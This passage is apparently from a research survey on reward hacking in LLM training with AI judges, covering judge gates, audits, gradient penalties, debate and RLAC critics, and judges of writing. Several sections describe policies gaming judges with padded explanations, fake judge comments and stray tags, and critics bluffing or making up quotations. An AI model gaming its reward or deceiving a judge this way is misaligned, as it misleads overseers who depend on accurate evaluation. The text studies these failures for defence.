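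Wang used two pairs chosen in advance to test whether what matters is the judge's lead over the policy rather than the judge's own quality. The first pair matched the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the second matched the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's lead was greater in the first pair, in both size and skill, but *h* reached 0.5 at about step 26 there and step 90 in the second. A second comparison pointed the same way, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they score.

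### A gate that exploitable judges passed

Wang kept Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo judges for a blind test with an AUC threshold of 0.60. All three passed, with AUCs between 0.759 and 0.842, while a smaller Llama model failed and was excluded. Policies then exploited all three. By the end, two of the judges accepted at least 89% of wrong answers, and OLMo-2-1B had helped reduce its policy's accuracy to 2%.

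This is a very direct test of a one-time gate, because the judges passed it on the same kind of problem, with answers from the same policy. But the gate was lenient, since a judge could pass while scoring the wrong answer higher in two out of every five pairs.

A threshold of 0.86 would have excluded every judge except the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In hindsight, that would have prevented the worst results, because both policies trained with this judge were as accurate at step 150 as at the start. But neither policy had improved, and the judge was accepting about half of their wrong answers.

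AUC did correctly rank the three blind-test judges by how deeply the policy would fool them, though a random ranking would be right one time in six. Another measure, which Wang chose from eight candidates because it best fit the earlier runs, got one of the three pairwise comparisons wrong. For now, AUC looks more useful for choosing between judges than for declaring one safe.

### Testing whether the judge rewards padding

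A one-time test might work better if it included the tricks a policy is likely to learn. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a task where a program can score explanations exactly. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depends on up to ten facts, such as the user's role. These facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all to determine which facts settled the decision. The exact score rewards the model for citing those facts and penalises it for citing irrelevant ones.

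Training on the exact score raised that score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on sets of rules the policy had not seen. The researchers then trained the same policy with flawed checkers and measured the results with the exact program. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so extra facts did not lower the score. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three would have been enough. The final policy scored 0.940 on the flawed checker, but its exact score had fallen to 0.667.

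An audit of the checkers exposed this flaw without needing a policy. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. For answers that are simply right or wrong, selection error equals 1 − AUC, so Wang's gate allowed an error of up to 0.40. The checker that ignored padding had an error of 0.208. The audit also recorded whether each checker scored explanations too high or too low on average.

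In the original set of runs, these measurements fitted the harm from training fairly well:

loss in exact score ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. A step has no learning signal when all the answers in a group get the same reward. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half the steps, the predicted loss is 0.18 for a generous checker and 0.08 for a harsh one. The researchers think the loss is larger with a generous checker because it rewards a bad habit the policy can learn, while a harsh one mostly fails to reward good answers.

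Training with the checker that ignored padding still did harm in all ten repeat runs with other software and models, but the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. A developer can use the audit to tell that a checker is dangerous, but not to predict how much damage it will do.

One of the checkers used a language model, Claude Haiku, to identify the facts an explanation cited. Its selection error was 0.090, and it scored slightly too low on average. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, almost the same as with the exact program. This is encouraging for one-time testing, but it was a single run, and the team did this audit after the original runs had finished, so the audit wasn't used to decide whether the checker was good enough to train with. Haiku also only had to recognise which facts the explanation mentioned, and a program did the rest. A judge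 of fiction would also have to decide what counts as good.

Even a gold score can hide padding. When the researchers tested their models on rules from real software, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779. It cited nearly every fact, which lowered its score only a little under these rules. The padding showed up only in the separate figure for precision, the share of cited facts that mattered.

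### Why the judge's own scores cannot expose its errors

A developer who cannot rule out exploitation in advance could try to correct it during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this requires information from outside the judge. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

They imagine a judge that accepts both A and B as answers to the same question. The judge gives the same verdicts whether both answers are right or B is wrong, so training produces the same answers, rewards and updates. A monitor with access only to this record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, so it will be wrong in one of them. Similarly, an automatic correction that suppresses B when B is wrong will also suppress B when A is the wrong answer. Knowledge of the task removes the ambiguity. For example, if the question asks for the sum of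 5, 8 and 28, anyone who can add can tell which answers are right.

Moya and colleagues also work out when accepted wrong answers, which they call hacks, become more common relative to right ones. In their simplest example, the policy has one right answer, one hack and one rejected answer to choose from, with probabilities *p*_G, *p*_H and *p*_N. Under idealised training, the logarithm of *p*_H/*p*_G changes at the rate

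(1 − *p*_G − *p*_H)(*p*_H − *p*_G)

If the policy gives the hack 30% of the time and the right answer 20%, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The hack's lead grows even though both answers earn the same reward, because the policy already produces the hack more often.

In a real model, the answers share weights, and the condition for hacks to gain ground is more complicated:

(**s**_H − **s**_G) · (**s**_G − **s**_N) + *q*‖**s**_H − **s**_G‖² > 0

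Each **s** is the direction in which a change to the weights most increases the log-probability of that group of answers, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The second term is never negative and, if the directions stay fixed, it grows as hacks become more common. The first term is positive when a change that favours right answers over rejected ones favours hacks even more, as learning to write a tidy, confident solution might. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, training makes hacks rarer relative to right answers despite the judge's errors.

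### Correcting the policy with audits

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose checking during training whether some of the accepted answers are correct. After each batch, their method does the following.

1. It uses the audited answers to estimate which change to the weights would make hacks more common.
2. It removes the part of that change that would alter the judge's overall acceptance rate.
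3. It makes the usual GRPO update, then moves the weights in the opposite direction to what remains.

The second step follows because, if the judge accepts every right answer, the acceptance rate is the share of answers that are right plus the share that are hacks. If hacks become rarer while the acceptance rate stays the same, right answers must become more common.

They tested the method on a small Qwen2 model that had to convert six digits into twelve according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint some of the time. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. Accuracy was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter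 of them, which took an average of 72 audits per run of 320 answers.

A simpler version without the second step did about as well in the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much. The full method improved faster, though. After five rounds with full auditing, it reached 85.0% on a separate set of problems, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version.

Unlike a one-time test, audits can catch exploits that appear during training, but they may take a lot of work. One of Wang's 150-step runs produced 9,600 answers, so auditing a quarter of those accepted could take up to 2,400 audits. The digit task had only one obvious hack, and Wang's varied mistakes might take more audits to correct. For a subjective task, every audit would also need a trusted opinion on whether the answer is good.

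### Keeping the policy away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a cheaper correction that needs no audits. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the score. Good answers should be less fragile, because small changes in an answer's meaning should not change its true quality much. Their method therefore maximises

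*J* − γ‖∇*J*‖²

where *J* is the average reward, ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how to steer towards flatter regions. The program reuses the same answers for both calculations, so the extra cost is small.

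They also trained policies on GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge. It scored correctness from 1 to 5 and, unlike Wang's judges, saw the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Source of reward | Penalty | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge | KL | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge | Gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% |
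| Checking program | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Checking program | Gradient | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage and worked better than the usual KL penalty, but training with the judge still gave worse results than training with the program.

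The penalty also made up for a weaker judge. The smaller policy did about as well with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and the penalty as with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. Training took 84 minutes with the smaller judge and 88 with the larger one. A developer may therefore be able to use a judge that would be too weak without the penalty, so the pass mark for a one-time test of the judge depends on the training method.

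The method cannot identify which accepted answers are wrong, so the proof by Moya and colleagues applies to it. In one of their small simulations, hacks still became more common with a gradient penalty. The method's success depends on whether the hacks are fragile. Brackets and strange tags may well be, but a judge that accepts almost any fluent solution could reward Wang's arithmetic mistakes over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then steer the policy towards the hack, though they did not see this in their experiments. The gradient would stay small in such a run, so a developer monitoring it would see no sign of trouble.

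## Debate training: adding a critic that argues against the answer

In debate, a second model is meant to point out errors like the wrong sums that Wang's judges accepted. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 training AI systems by having them argue against each other before a judge, who may know less than either of them. Early experiments mostly tested whether the arguments helped the judge reach better verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and each debater had an even chance of being assigned the wrong one.

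In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested whether debate also keeps a policy from exploiting its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared training with and without a critic on competition mathematics. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

### One model in two roles

The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, acts as both solver and critic. It writes a solution, then reads it and writes an objection of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and judges whether the solver's final answer is right. This judge is frozen and is not given the answer key, which is used only for the gold evaluation.

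The judge votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If the solver wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If a better objection switched two of those votes, each would get 0.5. A trick that impresses the judge therefore brings the solver less reward if the critic can expose it. The critic improves along with the solver because they share the same weights.

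The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. Wang's experiments included almost no cases like this.

### Measuring hacking as a loss of correlation

Kenton and colleagues track how well the judge's verdicts agree with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

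MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose a solver gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 65 of the right and 10 of the wrong. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If the solver then learns to get 25 of the wrong answers accepted, the MCC drops to 0.15, although the judge is still correct 70% of the time. The team treats a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, which the false-positive rate does not measure.

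### What happened with and without the critic

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stays close to the peak |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The MCC fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with the critic. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but warns that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

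What happened afterwards matters more than the two-point difference. The team needed the answer key to find each peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop a judge-only run, and could easily end up with a much worse policy than the best one the run produced.

In the judge-only runs, the solver learned crude tricks, writing comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary could type the letters left on a pile after lunch. The correct count is 704, but the solver answered 128, overlooking that the last letter might arrive later in the afternoon or that the secretary might already have typed it. It then added remarks from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who approved of the logic, and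 the real judge accepted the answer. The judge's written evaluations also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a real critic, the solver still took shortcuts, but it did not develop the same tricks. Some of the critic's objections were very good. In one case, the solver minimised an expression by assuming that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that no suitable numbers reach that bound, and the judge checked the claim and ruled against the solver.

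Part of the benefit may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only runs' learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The team reports no judge-only run at the lower rate, so debate may have delayed some of the hacking rather than prevented it. There is some evidence against this. When the team paired solvers with critics from slightly different points in training, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run, and accuracy did not fall during the rest of the run.

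Two simpler changes failed. Asking the solver to number its steps lowered accuracy and eventually made hacking worse. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking than scoring solutions one at a time. Kimi K2's critic also compares answers in pairs, but it has rubrics and regular updates that this judge lacked.

The team also noticed that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did. One possible reason is that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that even a few exploitable prompts could greatly change how the policy behaves on other prompts.

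### A weaker judge and an extra round

The team next weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Training with the judge alone now led to hacking sooner. Adding a critique kept the MCC more stable, and letting the solver write a rebuttal helped further. With the rebuttal, validation accuracy nearly matched that of the original judge with a single critique. The original judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

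Testing a judge once in advance measures only its starting MCC, but Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for the policy. The handicapped judge with a rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the original judge with one critique, but its MCC fell at about the same rate.

The transcripts from these runs are less reassuring than the curves. Without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. In the rebuttal round, the solver responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations of its own.

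### The critic can hack the judge too

Because the critic's reward is 1 − *r*, it has as much incentive to exploit the judge as the solver does. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every prompt, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Training had rewarded the critic for length because the judge favoured long objections. Word limits, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think hacking by the critic is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

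The standard prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but this did not restrain it. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and it developed the same habits as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

The DeepMind post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that developers can tolerate false objections from the critic if they make the solver more careful, because after training developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. One experiment gives this some support. When the team told both players to mislead the handicapped judge, the judge made worse decisions, but the solver's accuracy still peaked at about the usual level. The post nevertheless counts the critic's bluster as a serious limitation.

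*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) that found more of this behaviour. The study's solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they debated problems from the MATH benchmark. The judge was either a weaker Llama model or a copy of the same Qwen model. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training, and with the weaker judge it rose further than in runs without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

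The solver learns from differences between rewards, so its accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic hacks the judge with spurious objections, cutting the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 30% and of wrong answers from 50% to 10%. The solver is not hacking the judge. Its average reward falls sharply, but it still earns more for a right answer than for a wrong one.

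Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to how hard the problems were for the model. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Difficulty could well matter, since a critic that mostly faces right answers can win only by attacking them. But the word limit on critiques is at least as good an explanation, because DeepMind's own critic came to dominate the game when its critiques had no word limit. Neither team tested the two explanations against each other.

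### Validating the critic on checkable tasks

A developer could apply staged validation to the critic as well as the judge. The DeepMind team tried something close to this by freezing the solver and training the critic with the answer key. In one version, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. This critic improved slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely.

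So a critic can pass a test on mathematics and still have little influence on the reward. Critique-RL found a related problem, that rewarding useful advice did not produce accurate verdicts. A developer could make the accurate critic the judge, but its verdicts would then set the reward, and the policy could learn to exploit it. This happened to the frozen judge in *Cooper*, which was accurate at first.

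*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes a better test, which examines the critic and the judge together. It uses five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The debaters wrote programs or solved visual logic puzzles. The judge decided whether each answer was right, either after the solver had argued for it unopposed or after a debate. The paper scores the judge by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything.

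Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of critic and judge, depending on the models and the prompt, and cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after the critic had argued. Elasky and colleagues suggest auditing both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on checkable tasks before using debate. They present this rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, and they did not test whether it transfers to subjective tasks.

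The audit also tests models before they train on the debates. DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, so a pair could pass the audit and then behave differently as training continues.

This would be less of a problem if the critic did not need training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on AI oversight, got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Instead of training models, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then imitated training by selecting the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores and lowered accuracy. Adding critiques prevented the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging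 critiques instead of average ones made no clear difference.

The group's estimates are too noisy to rule out a benefit from training the critic. Selection also treats each problem separately, so a solver cannot learn across problems what a fixed critic tends to miss. Reinforcement learning allows a solver to learn this, as experiments with another method show.

### RLAC: a critic whose objections face an outside check

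*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the critic's incentive to bluff. The critic names one likely error in the policy's answer, and an external checker determines whether the error is real. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is, the policy gets 1 if it isn't, and the other gets 0. Capital letters and accusations don't help the critic, because it has no judge to persuade.

The method rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if the answer *a* to prompt *s* meets criterion *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so its score is the minimum of *R* over all of them. Checking every criterion may be impossible, as with the endless inputs a program might receive. Training therefore looks for

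max over policies, min over critics, of the average *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*)

If the critic always picked a criterion that the answer fails, whenever there is one, checking that criterion alone would show whether the answer meets all of them. In practice, critics miss some errors, and the policy earns the full reward for those flawed answers.

Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes successful outputs more probable relative to unsuccessful ones. The critic succeeds when it finds a real error. In one programming task, the policy had to write a function that resized a drawing without erasing it, but its function deleted everything. The untrained critic tested the function on an empty drawing, which could not reveal the error, while the trained critic used a drawing that had content.

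### Biographies and code

For biographies, the checker first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic can't win by inventing a mistake. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia using FactScore, an automatic fact-checking system. Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every training biography, and with ArmoRM, a numerical reward model. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

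| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did about as well as exhaustive checking with roughly a sixth of the checks. Its lead over FactTune-FS was similar with the smaller Qwen3-4B, averaging 0.831 to 0.793 over three runs. On medical topics the lead was smaller, at 0.955 to 0.945.

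However, FactScore supplied both the training signal and the final score, so these experiments have no independent gold evaluator. If FactScore tends to accept certain false claims, RLAC would train the policy to make them, and the results would not show it. Wu and colleagues describe ArmoRM's results as reward hacking, but the share of correct facts rose in the eight-sentence runs. The label better fits the four-sentence runs with Qwen3-8B, where the share fell from 0.696 to 0.654.

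For code, the critic proposes an input for the policy's program. The checker runs that program and a reference solution on the input, and counts any difference in their outputs as an error. With only 2,000 training problems, RLAC raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on ordinary unit tests raised it to 55.9, and using a reward model raised it to 55.3. RLAC also ran 192,000 tests during training instead of 7.86 million.

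The team repeated both experiments with a frozen critic. In the programming runs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned what they checked, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of about two of the benchmark's 164 problems. The drop in useful tests is therefore stronger evidence for training the critic.

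With biographies, the policy trained with the frozen critic learned to write less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, whereas the policy with the trained critic gave 21.6. The frozen critic still led slightly on the share of facts that were correct, at 0.825 compared with 0.817, but a score that counts only this share rewards leaving facts out. Replacing the checker's rulings with random ones lowered the share to 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 before training.

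### From mathematics to essays

RLAC depends on objections that are either true or false and on a checker that can determine which. A reader can confirm some objections to a short story, such as that a character dies in one scene and speaks in the next. No checker can confirm that the ending is sentimental or the dialogue dull. A developer could use a learned judge to settle such points, but the critic would then earn its reward by persuading a model, as in debate. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to story writing but did not test this.

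Debate needs no such checker during training, which makes it more attractive for subjective tasks. But DeepMind's results come entirely from mathematics, so applying them to essays or advice is an extrapolation. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive but unsound one when a question has no objective answer. A judge can check a disputed step in mathematics by working through it, but no similar calculation can test a critic's claim that a poem's imagery is stale.

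The DeepMind experiment also relied on an answer key, although the key was not used in the reward. By checking answers against it, the team found that accuracy collapsed without a word limit on critiques and held up with one. A developer training on essays could use the limit that worked for mathematics, but would have no key to check whether it still worked. In place of a key, the DeepMind post suggests using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as the gold evaluator.

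## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to judging writing?

Moonshot argued that updating Kimi K2's critic on mathematics and code would ground its judgments of writing. That works only if practice at telling right answers from wrong ones also makes a model better at telling good writing from dull writing.

Training a model on mathematics may make it better at writing replies (*policy transfer*) or at scoring them (*judge transfer*). Staged validation depends on judge transfer. Evidence of policy transfer doesn't establish judge transfer, because a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge someone else's answer to it.

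### A benchmark without the obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese). The texts range from poems and short stories to marketing emails. Both texts in a pair answer the same request, and the team tried to keep grammar, factual accuracy and length from deciding which was better.

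Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies, or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different.

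The team then measured how often 21 judges chose the text that the annotators preferred. Guessing would earn 50%.

| Type of judge | Number | Average accuracy | Range across judges and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Prompted language models | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Reward models that reason first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

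*Beyond Correctness* contrasts the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a drop of 42 points. In many RewardBench pairs, the worse answer contains a factual error, a bug in code or something unsafe. This suggests that the judges had learned mostly to detect mistakes, and had little other basis for choosing once the filter removed them.

The exact size of the drop is less informative, because the 95% is a general figure for reward models and the team does not report RewardBench scores for the four models it tested. One of the four, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to do well at chat.

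Of the models in the test, AceMath comes closest to being a judge of checkable tasks only. Its choices matched the annotators' on 53.5% of the Chinese pairs, hardly better than guessing. Its English score was 46.8%, but this may be a copying error, since seven of its eight genre scores are identical to those of a different reward model.

### Do judges that reason first have better taste?

The 81.8% comes from one judge, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. This judge writes an analysis before its verdict, and *Beyond Correctness* suggests that judging taste may require this kind of reasoning. But the other two judges of this type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning did not consistently help the prompted language models either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, scored 68.7%.

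Later tests make the advantage look smaller still. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same RM-R1 judge on WritingPreferenceBench and got 59.8%. They do not specify the language, but that score is far below both the judge's original English score and its original Chinese score of 73.3%. Their own best judge, which writes a rubric before comparing the texts, reached 63.2%.

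On another benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), judges that write out their verdicts did worse on writing than on reasoning. One scored 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing, while a numerical reward model scored 65.9% on reasoning and 67.7% on writing. Reasoning before giving a verdict may still help some judges a little, but the evidence no longer supports a 30-point advantage. A judge's higher accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't guarantee that a model trained with it will write better. Raychev and colleagues tested that separately.

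### Could the human preferences be the problem?

If annotators choose almost at random, even a judge with excellent taste will score poorly. Suppose 30% of the labels differ from what most readers would prefer. A judge that always agreed with most readers would score 70%, and one that agreed with them 90% of the time would score 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

*SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on chatbot replies. The correlation between one person's ranking of the models and the overall ranking averaged only 0.04, though it rose to 0.43 when the analysts calculated the personal rankings differently. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when annotators agree about as often as they would by chance, the majority preference depends heavily on which people took part.

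*Beyond Correctness* does not report how often its annotators agreed. Its requirement that two of three annotators favour the same text is a weak test, because with only two texts there is always such a majority unless some annotators give a tie. The minimum score gap is a stricter test.

But people sometimes agree about stories. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers annotated 100 samples by hand and agreed 91.6% of the time, more often about quality than about diversity. The labels in WritingPreferenceBench also can't be pure noise, because a judge predicted 81.8% of the English ones.

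However, that judge may have done well by favouring long texts rather than by recognising good writing. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, despite the check on length. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the difference. *Beyond Correctness* does not report how well a judge would score by always choosing the longer text, so it is hard to tell how much length matters.

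The results for English scripts also suggest that noisy labels don't fully explain the low scores. Thirteen of the 14 prompted language models scored below 50% on them, and three scored only 17.4%. Random labels would pull scores towards 50%, not far below it. Noise probably lowers every judge's score, but the models also appear to share a preference that the annotators did not. The sample is small, about 23 pairs judging by the percentages.

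### Better checkers were not better judges of writing

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on both skills. On a sample from WritingPreferenceBench, each judge saw pairs of texts in both orders and chose between them. On a sample from VerifyBench, it read a long solution and decided whether the final answer was right, without seeing a reference answer. The results for seven of the judges follow.

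| Judge | Correct verdicts on solutions | Agreement with annotators on writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 45.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 51.1% |

A developer who picked the best judge of solutions would get GPT-5.2, which did barely better than guessing on writing. The best judge of writing was the second worst at checking solutions. GPT-4o-mini was worst at both, so the two skills are not opposed either. Seven judges are too few to reveal a weak relationship.

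The table is evidence against using a mathematics test to choose a judge of fiction. It doesn't show how training on checkable tasks affects a model's judgment of writing, because the models also differ in many other ways. To measure that effect, we would need to test the same model before and after such training.

### OLMo-2 as a judge at each stage of training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, made such measurements on two families of open 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2 has four public versions: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO on preference pairs, and a final one after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr has three, ending with DPO.

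To check that each version could judge at all, the researchers showed it a short story next to a copy with its words shuffled. They used six stories for each of ten prompts, making 60 pairs per judge, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
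| OLMo-2, fine-tuned | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, after checkable tasks | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

When the question was about creativity, both base models passed and every trained judge failed. The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A", whichever story was in that position. The fine-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and the researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

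OLMo-2 already failed this way after fine-tuning, so training on checkable tasks did not cause the failure. That training did not fix the problem either. After the final stage, OLMo-2 preferred the intact story in only one more of the 60 pairs than before. When asked about creativity, it still favoured longer stories, and stories in one of the two positions, about as strongly.

This is weak evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to judging writing. The final stage taught OLMo-2 to solve problems, whereas K2's critic learns from answers that a program has marked. The judges were small and had to answer without reasoning first. They also did better on ordinary pairs of stories than the check suggests, because their choices varied with the stories instead of always favouring one position. The researchers collected no human ratings of creativity in the main study, so they cannot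 say whether those choices were good.

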